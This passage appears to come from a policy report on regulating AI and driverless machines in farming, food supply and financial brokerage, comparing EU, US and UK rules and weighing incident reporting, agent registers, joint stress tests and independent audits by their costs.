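The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many field robots. A self-driving machine must work inside a protected area or be able to detect nearby people, animals and obstacles. A supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. If the machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale. The May 2026 agreement on the AI Act left AI in machinery mainly to these rules.

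Tractors fall mostly under separate EU approval rules from 2013, which largely assume a driver is on board. A driverless tractor and a small weeding robot can therefore face different rules even if they use the same cameras and software.

The US has no federal safety standard specifically for driverless tractors. Congress also bars the federal workplace-safety agency from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. California has long required a driver at the controls of most moving farm machinery, and in 2022 its workplace-safety board turned down a tractor maker's request to change the rule. Requiring a driver prevents accidents with unattended machines but also removes most of the labour savings from driverless tractors.

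### Does anyone monitor shared AI systems in food?

No food authority appears to monitor shared dependence on AI as central banks do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms' use of AI every two years, and the Bank tracks the risk that an AI supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once. There seems to be no comparable survey of how many greenhouses use the same controller or food distributors the same ordering model.

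Governments have arrangements that can reveal a cyberattack or a food shortage, but these aren't designed to find a shared AI supplier before it fails. EU cybersecurity law requires medium-sized and large food manufacturers and wholesalers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, but it generally leaves out farms. The US Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration are jointly responsible for protecting food as critical infrastructure, and the UK government reports to Parliament on food security at least every three years. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes some systems that keep water, gas and electricity supplies running, but not food supplies.

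In a basic, inexpensive survey, a few hundred large growers, distributors and retailers could report who supplies their AI software and how many days they could work without it. Their answers would show whether the problem is serious enough to need more regulation.

### What the main proposals would fix

| Proposal | Failure it would address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A fault that looks like bad luck to each user | Staff time, and firms' fear that reports will lead to lawsuits |
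| Register of agents | Nobody knows which accounts share a faulty model | Constant updates and less privacy |
| Joint stress tests | Many firms stop or sell at the same time | Staff time at every firm involved |
| Independent audits | A safeguard that is missing or doesn't work | Repeated testing as the software changes |

Incident reporting is especially useful for rare faults. Suppose a model's fault causes one wrong order a month for every 10,000 accounts. A broker with 2,000 accounts would see a case about once every five months and might never notice a pattern. If 50 such brokers reported to the same database, the database would receive ten cases a month. Firms will report more honestly if regulators don't punish them for every mistake they disclose.

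A register could show which agents to stop when a model fails. Adoni found that nine of the ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents allow Claude, but this doesn't show how many customers use it. A full register of private agents would be hard to maintain because a customer can switch models in minutes. Brokers that supply the agent themselves could easily record the model's name and version with each order. For outside agents, brokers would have to rely on what the customer or the software reported.

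Joint stress tests are the best way to study failures that no single firm can see. Banks could rehearse the loss of a shared AI provider, and a food distributor and its shops could practise a week without electronic ordering. The food exercise might reveal that two distributors plan to rely on the same backup warehouse. But a test covers only the scenarios its designers think of.

The cost of an independent audit depends heavily on what the auditor has to prove. To be 95% confident that a driverless tractor misses fewer than one person in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. At ten minutes each, the trials take 500 hours, and a major software update could make the result out of date. An auditor can check that a broker blocks orders above $200 in a few minutes by placing a test order for $201. Regulators could therefore require audits of hard limits long before they could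 afford to audit every model's judgement.
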